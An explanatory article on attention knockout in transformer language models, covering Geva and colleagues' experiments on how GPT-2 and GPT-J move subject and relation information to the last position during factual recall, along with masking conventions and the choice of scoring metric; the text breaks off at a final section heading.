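# Attention knockout over a window of layers: testing where a language model moves factual information

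## How a language model gets from a subject to an answer

Attention knockout is a technique for tracing how information moves inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. The experimenter stops one place in the input text from drawing on another over a chosen run of layers, and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. In their standard example, a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

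Attention knockout belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the procedures inside trained networks. The procedure that leads to "Apple" emerged from training rather than being written by a programmer, and it is stored in billions of numerical parameters. But researchers can look at every intermediate number, change any of them, and run the model again on the same prompt.

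### The fact and the prompt

Experiments on factual recall usually break a fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation (being owned by) and an attribute (Apple). The prompt supplies the first two and the model must supply the third. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CounterFact dataset. Geva and colleagues drew their prompts from it the following year and kept only those that the model under study already completed correctly, so the method explains how a model gets a fact right but not why it gets one wrong.

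A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The two models in the 2023 study, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They predict one token at a time, so "the attribute" in practice means the first token of the answer. For "Washington", that might be "Wash".

For simplicity, we treat each word of "Beats Music is owned by" as one token, so the prompt has five positions. "Beats" and "Music" are the subject positions, "is" and "owned" are relation positions, and "by" is the last position, from which the model predicts the next token.

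### A running vector at every position

The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used and 28 in GPT-J. The vectors at all the layers form a grid, with the five positions along one side and the layers along the other.

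Each layer adds to the vectors it receives:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector at some position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part at that position, and m(l) is the output of its MLP. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In GPT-2, the MLP works on the vector after a(l) has been added to it, while GPT-J computes a(l) and m(l) in parallel from x(l−1).

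In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vector at "Music" halfway up the stack can therefore still contain much of the original embedding, along with what twenty-odd layers have added.

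### How an attention head reads

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs add up. The design goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. At every position, a head multiplies the running vector by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. To update position i, the head compares the query at i with the key at each position j that i may read:

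score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the running vector at i.

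In a made-up example, one head at the last position, "by", gives scores of 1 to "Beats", 3 to "Music", 0 to "is", 2 to "owned" and 0 to "by" itself. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.08, 0.62, 0.03, 0.23 and 0.03. If the value vectors are of similar size, most of what this head adds at "by" comes from the value vector at "Music". That is all we mean when we say that one position "reads" or "attends to" another. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head reads, which depends on the queries and keys, is separable from what it carries over, which depends on the value and output matrices.

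Models that generate text from left to right also have a causal mask. No position may read a later one, and the network enforces this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly zero. (Attention knockout uses the same device on links that the model would normally have.)

Because of the mask, "Beats" cannot attend to "Music", so "Music" is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. Neither position can attend to the words after the name, so each has the same vector at every layer whether the prompt continues with "is owned by" or "was founded in". The model must therefore combine the subject and relation at a later position.

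### Why the subject has to cross an attention edge

Only attention can carry information from "Music" to "by", because the other parts of the network work on each position separately. The embedding step looks up each token on its own. Vaswani and colleagues specify that the feed-forward network applies "to each position separately and identically". Layer normalization, a rescaling step left out of the equation above, uses only the numbers in the vector it rescales, and the additions also happen within a position. Geva and colleagues base their method on the fact that attention is the only part of the model that communicates between positions.

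Elhage and colleagues describe the extreme case, a transformer with no layers. It can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If the current token is "by", the model has no information that points to "Apple".

Information about the subject can therefore affect the answer only by crossing at least one attention edge, the link that carries information from one position to another at one layer. This follows from the architecture. Blocking every edge from "Beats" or "Music" to the positions after the subject, in all layers, would make the prediction the same for any other two-token subject.

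The architecture does not determine which edges carry the information, and there are many candidates. In a 48-layer model, "by" can read "Music" directly at any of 48 layers. It can also get the information indirectly, if "owned" reads "Music" at one layer and "by" reads "owned" at a later one. A position that passes information on is called a relay, and "owned" alone offers 1,128 such two-step routes, one for each pair of layers. Attention knockout was designed to find out experimentally which routes matter.

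The argument holds for standard transformers, including GPT-2 and GPT-J. Some recent models have other ways to move information between positions. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, three of every four layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent mechanism (Qwen Team, 2026, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*). This mechanism compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state, which it updates token by token, and also mixes neighbouring positions through short convolutions. Models with no attention layers need their own definition of an edge, and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) provides it for one such family.

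Blocking attention would not be enough to isolate the subject in a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In two of its layers, the model looks up stored vectors in tables keyed by the last two, three and four tokens. At "by", the four-token key would be "Music is owned by", so part of the subject's name affects the last position without crossing any attention edge. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting these tables to zero lowers the model's accuracy by 36.8 points, from 52.4%, on PopQA, a test of factual questions about little-known entities.

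### From the last vector to a probability

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Another softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(Apple) = exp(logit of Apple) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Because the final vector is a sum, each head and each MLP contributes an amount to the logit of "Apple", and these amounts add up if we treat the final normalization as a fixed rescaling. Contributions to the probability don't add up this way, because the effect of a given logit increase depends on the starting probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. For example, adding 2 to the logit of "Apple" raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.2% to only about 1.5%.

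Likewise, a loss of 2 logits brings a prediction at 88% down to 50%, but one at 99.9% only down to about 99.3%. Attention knockout measures changes in probability, so the same loss in logits can give two prompts very different scores.

### Looking, removing and copying

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to get about where an answer comes from, but two studies from 2019 made researchers wary of relying on them. If a head at "by" gives "Music" a weight of 0.62, the answer does not necessarily depend on "Music". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of how much each input mattered, and that very different attention patterns could yield equivalent predictions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) reported that higher weights often went with larger effects on the model's decision, but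 that in many cases the highest weights had little effect.

A large attention weight does not guarantee that a head moves much information. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector moves almost nothing, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out. Later layers may also not use what the head has written, or may cancel it. Weights show where a head attends, but an intervention is needed to find out whether the answer depends on it.

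An ablation is an intervention that replaces the output of a component, such as a head or an MLP, with an uninformative value to see how the prediction changes. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts. Attention knockout is a similar method. Geva and colleagues took the idea partly from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to see what goes wrong without it. Knockout is more selective than ablating a whole head, because it cuts only particular attention links and the head can still use the others.

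A language model is not trained with components zeroed out, so when removing one leads to a bad prediction, the cause may be the unfamiliar internal state as much as the missing information. Ferrando and colleagues raise this as a general concern about zero and noise interventions.

The other kind of intervention copies something in. Activation patching, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) lay it out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, takes three runs of the model. Adapted to the running example:

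1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "Beats Music is owned by", and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "YouTube Music is owned by", where the answer should be "Google".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place, say the position "Music" after layer 20, overwrite the vector with the saved clean one.

If "Apple" becomes likely in the third run, the copied vector held enough of the information that distinguishes the two prompts to restore the original answer. Researchers can also copy vectors from the corrupted run into the clean one to see which of them disrupt the original answer.

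Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to study facts. They add random noise to the subject's embeddings, with a spread three times the normal variation among embeddings, and then restore clean vectors one place at a time. Suppose that "Apple" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 5% with the noise, and 35% once a certain vector is restored. The total effect of the noise is 55 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that vector is 30. Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping the subject for a similar one, because they suspect that heavy noise also puts the model into states outside its normal range. In their experiments, the two ways of corrupting a prompt sometimes gave different results for which parts of the model were important.

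Geva and colleagues contrast causal tracing, which is used to locate the vectors that can restore the answer, with their own method, knockout, which is used to find the links through which the information travels.

The two kinds of intervention also support different conclusions. In these tests, a part is necessary if disturbing it alone breaks the correct prediction in an otherwise normal run, and sufficient if restoring it alone brings back the correct prediction in an otherwise corrupted run. Neither property implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show why.

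If two heads at "by" each copy enough from "Music" to produce "Apple", either one is sufficient (an OR gate). Removing one of them changes nothing, so a removal test would miss both, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings "Apple" back. If each head instead supplies half of what identifies the company, the answer depends on both (an AND gate). Removing either one then ruins the prediction, and restoring only one doesn't recover it. Attention knockout is a removal test, so it easily detects the AND gate but can miss the OR gate entirely.

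## What exactly is blocked, and how the effect is scored

To block an attention edge, the experimenter edits the causal mask. The mask is a table M with a row for every reading position r and a column for every position c that it might read. Each head adds M to its scores before the softmax:

weights(r) = softmax over c of [ query(r) · key(c) / √d + M(r, c) ]

In an ordinary run, the mask entry M(r, c) is 0 where position r can attend to position c, and minus infinity where c comes after r. Attention knockout sets further entries to minus infinity. For example, if r is "by" and c is "Music", setting M(r, c) to minus infinity makes the attention weight from "by" to "Music" zero. Geva and colleagues make this change in every head of every layer in a chosen window, leave the model's parameters and all other mask entries unchanged, and run the prompt again.

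Experimenters usually block whole sets of positions. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) study models that take in video and sound. For example, they block every question token from reading any video token by setting M(r, c) to minus infinity for every question position r and video position c. They call the position being read the "source", whereas Geva and colleagues use that word for the reading position, so it helps to check a paper's formula before interpreting its arrows.

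### What the block leaves open

No other position attends to the last one, so blocking the last position's edges leaves the vectors at "Beats", "Music", "is" and "owned" exactly as they were in the ordinary run. Information about the subject can still reach "by" directly at layers outside the window, or at any layer through an intermediate position such as "owned". Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may have moved between positions in earlier layers, which they call leakage, and they block several layers at once to reduce it.

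Knockout can also block all later positions from reading a token at once. According to Endy and colleagues, an earlier study of Mamba models by Sharma and colleagues did this. In our example, it would also stop "owned" from reading "Music" at the blocked layers. Endy and colleagues, who also study Mamba models, returned to blocking one reading position at a time, as in the original method.

### The sweep over layers

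One run with one window gives a single number. To find out at which layers an edge matters, the experimenter slides the window up the stack and repeats the measurement. For a model with L layers and a window of k layers, the procedure is roughly this:

```
for each prompt that the model completes correctly:
    N  = index of the last position
    p0 = probability of the answer in an ordinary run
    for centre = 1 to L:
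        window = the k layers around centre,
                 without any below 1 or above L
        for C in (subject, relation, last position):
            M = the ordinary causal mask
            for every layer in window, every head, every c in C:
                M(N, c) = minus infinity
            p1 = probability of the answer when the model uses M
            record (p1 - p0) / p0 under (C, centre)

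for each C: plot the average record against centre
```

With 48 layers and three blocked sets, GPT-2 needs 145 runs per prompt, or about 175,000 for the 1,209 prompts that Geva and colleagues used. This much computation limits which models people test. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) combine knockout with several other interventions. They put the total computation at about 150 times that of ordinary prediction, and give this as a reason for not testing models with more than 8 billion parameters.

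### Where a window appears on the plot

Geva and colleagues block nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and describe the window as lying "around" a layer. Niwa and colleagues describe the same convention more explicitly. Their window of nine is a layer plus its four neighbours on each side, and they plot the result at the central layer. Suharitdamrong and colleagues do the same with seven layers. Endy and colleagues also use nine, but plot each result at the *first* layer of the window, with its position given as a fraction of the model's depth.

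The same result can therefore appear at two different layers. If blocking layers 21 to 29 causes the largest drop, the dip is at 25 on a centred plot and at 21 on a plot by first layer. A shift of four layers matters little in a deep model. In the smallest models that Endy and colleagues tested, however, nine layers are 37.5% of the network, which implies 24 layers in total, so the shift is a sixth of the depth. When two papers seem to disagree slightly about the layers at which the subject matters, the first thing to check is whether they plot windows the same way.

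(There is also an off-by-one in the notation. Geva and colleagues number an edge by the vectors it connects, and the vectors that come out of layer l are the input to layer l + 1. The formula for blocking an edge at l therefore edits the mask of layer l + 1.)

A centred window also extends past the ends of the stack when it is near the first or last layer. Around layer 1, a window of nine would need four layers that don't exist. The 2023 paper does not specify how it handles this. The pseudocode above uses the simplest option, which is to drop the missing layers, so the window at layer 1 blocks only layers 1 to 5. In a 48-layer model, windows centred on layers 5 to 44 include all nine layers. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Geva and colleagues set the output of whole attention or MLP parts to zero over ten layers. They state that this window runs upward from its starting layer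 and stops at the model's last layer.

If the windows shrink near the first and last layers, the intervention is weaker at both ends of the curve than in the middle. A small effect at layer 1 or layer 48 is then partly a result of blocking five layers instead of nine. The alternative is to plot only full windows, which leaves 40 windows in GPT-2 and none centred on the first or last four layers.

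### Which positions each set contains

Geva and colleagues define the relation set as every position before the last that is not part of the subject. In their prompt "The headquarter of WWE is in", the relation set contains "The", "headquarter", "of" and "is". The last position is a separate set, and blocking it stops that position from attending to itself.

The first token belongs to the relation set in the WWE prompt but to the subject set in "Beats Music is owned by". Many models attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink, so a curve labelled "relation" can include the effect of blocking attention to that token. Geva and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which the last position could always attend to the first, and Endy and colleagues blocked the first token as a separate set.

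Prompts with more parts need more sets. Niwa and colleagues study facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They treat "2010" as one set, the name as another and "played" as the relation. "In" and the comma belong to no set, so no curve shows the effect of blocking them. Under the 2023 definition, "In", "2010", the comma and "played" would all count as relation. Niwa and colleagues also put five completed examples before each question and block edges only within the question, which leaves the first token of the whole input out of every set.

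### One head, with numbers

Setting an entry to minus infinity removes its weight and raises the others, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to 1. For example, in a model that puts a start marker before the prompt, a head at "by" might ordinarily give 0.50 of its attention to the two subject positions together, 0.30 to the start marker, 0.15 to "is" and "owned" together, and 0.05 to "by" itself. Blocking the subject positions reduces their weight to 0 and doubles the other weights to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

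If a head gave the blocked positions a total weight of a, blocking them multiplies every other weight by 1 / (1 − a). For a head with 10% of its attention on the subject, blocking the subject multiplies the other weights by only 1.11, but with 90% on the subject, the factor is 10. An appendix to *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives why masking inside the softmax gives the same result as deleting the masked weights afterwards and rescaling the rest.

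This calculation is exact only for the first layer of the window. In later layers, the vector at "by" differs from the one in the ordinary run, so it produces a different query, and the remaining weights can also shift relative to one another.

### Masking against value zeroing

Value zeroing, proposed by Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), replaces the value vector of a chosen position with zeros and leaves the attention weights unchanged. Applied to the subject, it removes what a head carries over from there. They evaluated the method on encoder models, which represent a text without generating a continuation.

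Zeroing a value vector affects every position that attends to it at that layer. Matching the selectivity of knockout requires canceling the vector's contribution at only one of those positions. In one experiment, Niwa and colleagues do this by computing attention weight × value vector × output matrix for the last subject token in each chosen head, then subtracting the result from the attention output at the last position. They recompute the contribution during the altered run so that later layers use the changed state.

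Geva and colleagues remark that value zeroing blocks effectively the same information as knockout. Both methods stop the subject's value vector from reaching the last position, but the heads produce different outputs. Suppose that full attention to the subject, the start marker, the relation positions and "by" would raise the logit of "Apple" by 4, 0, 1 and 2 respectively. These figures are invented; the attention weights are those of the head above.

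| Position read | Effect at full weight | Ordinary weight | Weight after masking | Weight after value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50, on a zero vector |
| Start marker | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Relation | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| "by" itself | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Head's total effect on "Apple"** | | **2.25** | **0.50** | **0.25** |

The two interventions nearly agree here, because the positions that gain weight have little to add. To see when they come apart, write s for the average of the subject's value vectors, weighted by attention, and v for the same average over all the other positions. The head's ordinary output, before the output matrix, is a·s + (1 − a)·v. Then:

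- masking changes the output by a·(v − s);
- value zeroing changes it by −a·s.

If the subject's value vectors are close to zero, value zeroing does almost nothing. Masking still multiplies everything else the head carries by 1 / (1 − a), so it may show an effect even though the subject supplied almost no content. Whether this produces false positives in practice needs to be tested. If s and v are equal, masking leaves the output unchanged, while value zeroing removes a fraction a of it.

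Value zeroing, however, does not cut the subject off completely, because the subject's key still takes part in the softmax and helps determine how much weight is left for the other positions. If a different subject drew 0.20 of the attention instead of 0.50, the head would pass on more from the other positions, even with the subject's value at zero. Masking removes this dependence too, but it disturbs the rest of the head more.

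Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared masking and value zeroing on the same token in a model that controls a simulated robot. The token marks the start of the input, draws a large share of the attention and has a small value vector. With all else held at its ordinary values, masking the token changed the output of the attention layers by 5.67 on average, and value zeroing changed it by 2.96. But masking changed the final actions far less, with a median deviation of 0.036, compared with 0.238 for value zeroing.

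So the intervention that disturbed the attention layers more had the smaller effect at the end, and Zheng and colleagues don't settle why. A start marker in a robot controller is very different from the subject of a factual prompt, so we can't infer from these figures how large the gap would be in GPT-2. They do show that the two methods aren't always interchangeable.

Mamba has no softmax over positions, so when Endy and colleagues set an entry of its position-to-position matrix to zero, the other entries in that layer stay the same. In GPT-2, blocking an entry makes the other weights grow. The paper's plots show the results for both models side by side, so part of any gap between the curves could come from this difference in the intervention.

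### Scoring the effect

The score in the original study is the relative change in the probability of the answer:

relative change = (p1 − p0) / p0

Here p0 is the answer's probability in the ordinary run, and p1 is its probability with the knockout. The answer is the token that the model predicted in the ordinary run. A fall from 0.50 to 0.20 gives a score of −60%.

A probability can't fall by more than 100%, but it can rise by much more if it starts low. One that starts at 0.05, for example, can rise by 1,900%. Large rises occurred in Mamba-1 when Endy and colleagues stopped the last position from drawing on itself over the final nine layers. The probability of the correct answer went to nearly 1 whatever it had been before, so a prompt that started at 0.10 would score about +900%, while one that started at 0.90 would score about +11%.

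A few prompts with low starting probabilities can therefore dominate the average relative change. Suppose one prompt falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and another rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The relative changes average +75%, although the average probability drops by 37%. Endy and colleagues also plot each prompt's probability before and after the knockout, which avoids the problem.

The simplest score used in other studies is the absolute change, p1 − p0, which Niwa and colleagues plot for their knockouts. In other experiments they use a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen competitor. For a question about Ronaldo's club in 2010, the answer is "Real Madrid" and the competitor could be "Juventus", his club in 2020. Niwa and colleagues also report a flip rate, the share of prompts for which the originally correct token is no longer ranked first.

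The choice of scale matters because the same disturbance gets a different score on each one. The table shows three invented prompts for which a knockout lowers the answer's logit by 2 and leaves all other logits unchanged.

| Answer before (runner-up) | Answer after | Relative change | Absolute change | Change in logit difference | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (0.10) | 0.03 | −84% | −17 points | −2 | yes |
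| 0.90 (0.05) | 0.55 | −39% | −35 points | −2 | no |
| 0.999 (0.0005) | 0.993 | −0.6% | −0.6 points | −2 | no |

Relative change gives the most weight to the least confident prediction, absolute change gives the most to the middle one, and both give little to the most confident. A logit difference weights the three equally, but it requires a sensible competing answer and doesn't reflect damage common to both candidates. For example, if a knockout lowers the logits of "Real Madrid" and "Juventus" by the same amount, the difference doesn't change, even if the model starts to predict something irrelevant. A flip rate is easy to understand but counts only changes in the top prediction.

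These differences make it hard to compare the depth of a dip across papers. A fall of 40% in one paper and a fall of 0.4 in another are different quantities, and converting between them requires the starting probabilities.

### Why only correctly answered prompts

Niwa and colleagues call it standard practice to analyse only the prompts that a model answers correctly. Geva and colleagues say in the notes to their released code that they do this to make sure the prediction involves extracting an attribute. If a model continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "the", it may be starting a longer phrase, and a change in the small probability of "Apple" would be difficult to interpret. Suharitdamrong and colleagues, whose models answer four-option questions, want each knockout to measure a loss of performance and not a coincidental change.

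The filter leaves out facts that a model has learned but does not rank first, for example because it ranks an article or a description higher. It also leaves out cases where blocking an edge would correct a mistake, which a score over all questions can capture. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked all text positions from attending to video and audio in the last five layers of one model, its accuracy on the full set of questions rose from 42.24% to 42.52%. If they had scored only the questions the model originally answered correctly, accuracy would have started at 100% and could not have risen.

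A correct answer does not guarantee that the model recalled a fact about the subject. Geva and colleagues give the example of a head in GPT-2 whose parameters link the token "van", as in the subject Philippus van Limborch, to "Amsterdam". A model could answer such a prompt correctly from the form of the name. The filter for correct answers keeps these lucky guesses along with real recall.

Each model also answers a different set of prompts correctly, so a difference between two models may reflect the prompts used to test them. To address this, Endy and colleagues used 672 prompts that all their main models completed correctly. They repeated the analysis on each model's own set of correct answers and found the same patterns, with minimal differences. The shared set is biased towards facts that even the weakest model can complete correctly.

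Niwa and colleagues apply a stricter filter, keeping a subject and relation only if the model answers correctly for at least two years that have different answers. This excludes cases where the model always names a player's most famous club. Smaller models answered too few of these questions for the analysis, so they used the four best performers among the models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that they tried.

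Selecting only correct answers also biases the results towards harm, because the answer starts in first place and almost any sufficiently large disturbance is more likely to lower its rank than to raise it. Niwa and colleagues control for this in their subtraction experiment. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the last subject token's contribution from heads chosen for their sensitivity to the relation flipped about 63% of the correct answers. Removing contributions of similar size from randomly chosen heads in the same layers still flipped 8% to 12% across the four models.

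## The first result: relation early, subject later

To complete "Beats Music is owned by", the model has to combine the subject, "Beats Music", with the relation, ownership. The architecture would allow this to happen at an intermediate position such as "owned", which would then pass the combined information on to "by", or at "by" itself, if that position reads the subject and the relation separately. Knockout can help distinguish these possibilities. If the model combines everything at "owned", stopping "by" from reading "Beats Music" should have little effect on the prediction. If it combines them at "by", stopping "by" from reading either "Beats Music" or "is owned" should make the prediction worse.

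Geva and colleagues found that blocking the last position from attending to either the relation or the subject positions makes the model's predictions worse. The last position depends on the relation positions mostly in the earlier layers and on the subject positions mostly in the middle and upper layers.

### The two curves

They tested GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), on 1,209 prompts and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on 1,199. The windows covered nine of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and five of GPT-J's 28, a little under a fifth in each case.

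In both models, blocking the subject positions in the middle and upper layers lowers the probability of the answer, by up to 60% at the lowest point of the curve and by less for other windows.

Blocking the relation positions lowers the probability by 35% to 45%, and this dip comes at earlier layers. In GPT-J, blocking them in windows across layers 5 to 20 still lowers the probability by about 20%, though most of this effect disappears when the last position can always attend to the first token of the prompt.

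The third experiment stops the last position, "by", from attending to itself. Geva and colleagues do not discuss its results. The block removes less than it might seem to, because the information already collected at "by" stays in that position's running vector.

The relation set leaves out the last token, which often expresses part of the relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", the word "by" already suggests an owner or a maker. This information starts out at the last position, so it never has to cross an attention edge. The relation curve measures only what the other relation words add, so comparing 60% with 45% doesn't show that the subject matters more than the relation.

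The order of the two dips is more informative than their depth. In the example, the subject comes first in the text, yet the last position depends on the relation at lower layers than on the subject. Geva and colleagues' explanation is that the vectors at the relation positions are useful very early, while the model keeps adding facts to the subject's vector for many layers.

### One prompt, step by step

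The paper's appendix shows ten single prompts, five for each model. One of the GPT-2 prompts is "Siemiatycze is located in the country of". Siemiatycze is a town in eastern Poland, so the answer is "Poland".

The name is too rare to have its own token, so it takes up several subject positions, one for each fragment. The relation positions are "is", "located", "in", "the" and "country", and the last position is "of". For these single-prompt examples, the window is ten layers instead of nine.

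Suppose the window covers ten early layers and "of" cannot attend to the relation positions there. It can still attend to the fragments of the name, but in those layers it cannot get the information that the sentence is about a location and should be completed with a country. If later layers do not make up for this, the final vector gives less support to country names in general, and the probability of "Poland" falls along with the others.

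The window can also be moved to ten upper layers, with the fragments of the town's name blocked instead. If the authors are right, the vector at "of" already contains the information from the relation words, so the model should still favour country names. But "of" can't get information from the town's name at the layers where it normally would, so the model should have more trouble picking "Poland" over "Russia", "Ukraine" and every other country that fits the sentence.

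Both blocks would lower the probability of "Poland", but for different reasons. Blocking the relation would remove information about what kind of answer is needed, while blocking the subject would remove information about which answer of that kind is correct. The probability of "Poland" alone cannot distinguish between these failures, so an experimenter would also have to look at which tokens gain probability.

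### Does the order of the words matter?

The order of the two dips might depend on where the subject appears in the prompt. Many CounterFact prompts open with the subject, but others, such as "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is", do not. Geva and colleagues therefore split the prompts by whether the subject comes first and repeated the experiment on each group.

This test is more demanding than it looks. The subject's positions can attend to the relation only when the relation comes first, as when "mother tongue" precedes "Pietro Mennea". The model could then combine subject and relation within the name and pass a finished answer to the prompt's last position, which would not need to attend to "mother tongue" directly.

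The subject dip appears at the same range of layers in both groups. Blocking the relation also does harm in both, and more when the relation comes first. We would expect the opposite if the model had finished combining the relation and the subject inside the name. The harm is also spread more widely, across all the layers.

Splitting the prompts by word order also moves the first token of the input from the subject set to the relation set. The authors suspect that this explains the difference, because blocking the first token usually does substantial harm whatever the word is. When they ran the main experiment with the first token always readable, both dips remained but were shallower. The timing of the subject dip is thus well supported for both word orders. The larger relation effect in the second group is weaker evidence, since it may have little to do with the relation.

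### Which part of the name

A subject often takes up several positions, and the main experiment blocks them all together. To find out which one matters, Geva and colleagues blocked all the subject positions except one in GPT-2. "Pietro Mennea", for example, consists of the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", which gives these three versions of the test:

| Subject token left readable | Tokens blocked | Usual effect on the answer's probability |
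|---|---|---|
| First ("Piet") | "ro", "Men", "nea" | falls by 50% to 100% |
| Next to last ("Men") | "Piet", "ro", "nea" | falls by 50% to 100% |
| Last ("nea") | "Piet", "ro", "Men" | little change |

The researchers had expected this because of the causal mask. Of the name's tokens, only "nea" can attend to the whole name. At "Men", the name so far is "Pietro Men", which could still refer to many different people.

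This is in some ways better evidence than the main curve. Each version blocks three positions out of four, so the number of blocked edges is the same, and only the choice of edges differs. If knockout did its harm simply by disturbing the attention heads, all three versions should do harm. (The match is not perfect, because heads may give "nea" more of their attention than the other tokens, and blocking it would then disturb them more.)

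The test also shows that the last subject token is usually sufficient among the subject positions, as well as necessary, at least while the rest of the model runs normally. When the last position can attend to no other part of the name, the prediction usually stays the same. The vector at "nea" may still contain information from "Piet", "ro" and "Men" that it picked up in earlier layers, because the test doesn't block those edges.

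Two details are puzzling. The range of 50% to 100% goes well above the main curve's 60%, although this test leaves one more subject position readable. The most likely explanation is that 60% is the low point of an average over all prompts, whereas the range describes what typically happens to a prediction, but the paper does not explain the difference. Also, when a prompt opens with a name of several tokens, the harmless version of the test blocks the first token of the input, which seems to conflict with the paper's report that blocking that token is harmful.

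"Usually" also allows for names that make the answer predictable before they end. The model can predict who owns a company called "Microsoft Something" from the first word, so it could get enough information at "by" by attending to that word alone.

### A check that blocks nothing

If the order of the dips were a side effect of blocking, a method that leaves the model undisturbed should not reproduce it. Geva and colleagues checked this using gradients. The gradient of the answer's logit with respect to a vector measures how much the logit would change if each number in the vector changed slightly. They multiplied this gradient by the vector, number by number, to estimate roughly how much the vector contributes to the logit. They then reduced the result to one score per position and scaled the scores within each layer to sum to 1.

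For "Beats Music is owned by", the score of "owned" is high only in the first few layers. The scores of the subject positions stay high until the late layers, and the score of "by" grows as the others shrink. By the last layer, "by" has nearly all of the total. This was inevitable because the model makes its prediction from the last-layer vector at "by", but the other positions could have lost their relevance in a different order.

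The averages over each model's prompts follow the same pattern. The relation positions lose much of their relevance after the first few layers, while the subject positions stay relevant until about two thirds of the way up, around layer 32 in GPT-2 and layer 19 in GPT-J.

This supports the timing but doesn't show which route the information takes. The vector at "Music" in layer 20 gets a high score whether "by" attends to it later or "owned" attends to it and passes the information on. The gradient combines all the paths from that vector to the answer, while knockout tests one set of edges. Gradients also describe the effect of very small changes, so they can mislead about the effect of making a whole vector unavailable.

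### From a fall in probability to a claim about information

The conclusion that subject information moves directly to the last position is an inference from the curves. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, only attention carries information from one position to another.
2. The knockout removes what the last position would have read from the subject positions in the chosen layers, and changes nothing else that matters to the answer.
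3. With those edges blocked, the probability of the answer falls sharply.
4. Therefore, information that the answer depends on crosses those edges in those layers.

The first premise follows from the architecture and the third is a measurement, so only the second is open to dispute. Taken literally, it is false, because masking also raises the attention weights on the other positions. But the inference still holds if this side effect is too small to account for the fall. The single-token test supports this, because blocks of the same size had very different effects depending on whether they included the last subject token.

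Geva and colleagues call an edge critical if blocking it severely degrades the prediction. By that definition, the measured fall is enough to make the subject edges critical, whatever caused the fall. The claim that critical *information* crosses those edges also needs the second premise, which can be easy to miss because both claims use the word "critical".

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than it may sound. It applies to a window, so a dip for layers 26 to 34 does not single out layer 30. It also describes an average over more than a thousand prompts, and some of them may work differently. And it does not identify the information. Perhaps the vector at "Music" already points to "Apple", or perhaps it identifies the company and a later part of the model supplies the owner. In both cases, blocking the edges would lower the probability of "Apple". (The authors used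 separate experiments to argue that attention heads in the upper layers extract the answer itself.)

The conclusion counts against the first possibility from the beginning of this section. If "owned" had collected everything about Beats Music and passed it on, blocking "by" from reading the subject positions would have lowered the answer's probability only a little. Relays may still play a part. At the lowest point of the curve, the answer keeps about 40% of its probability on average. Some of that could come from information that reached "by" through "owned", some from direct reading outside the window, and some from guessing based on the relation alone.

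### The tempting converse

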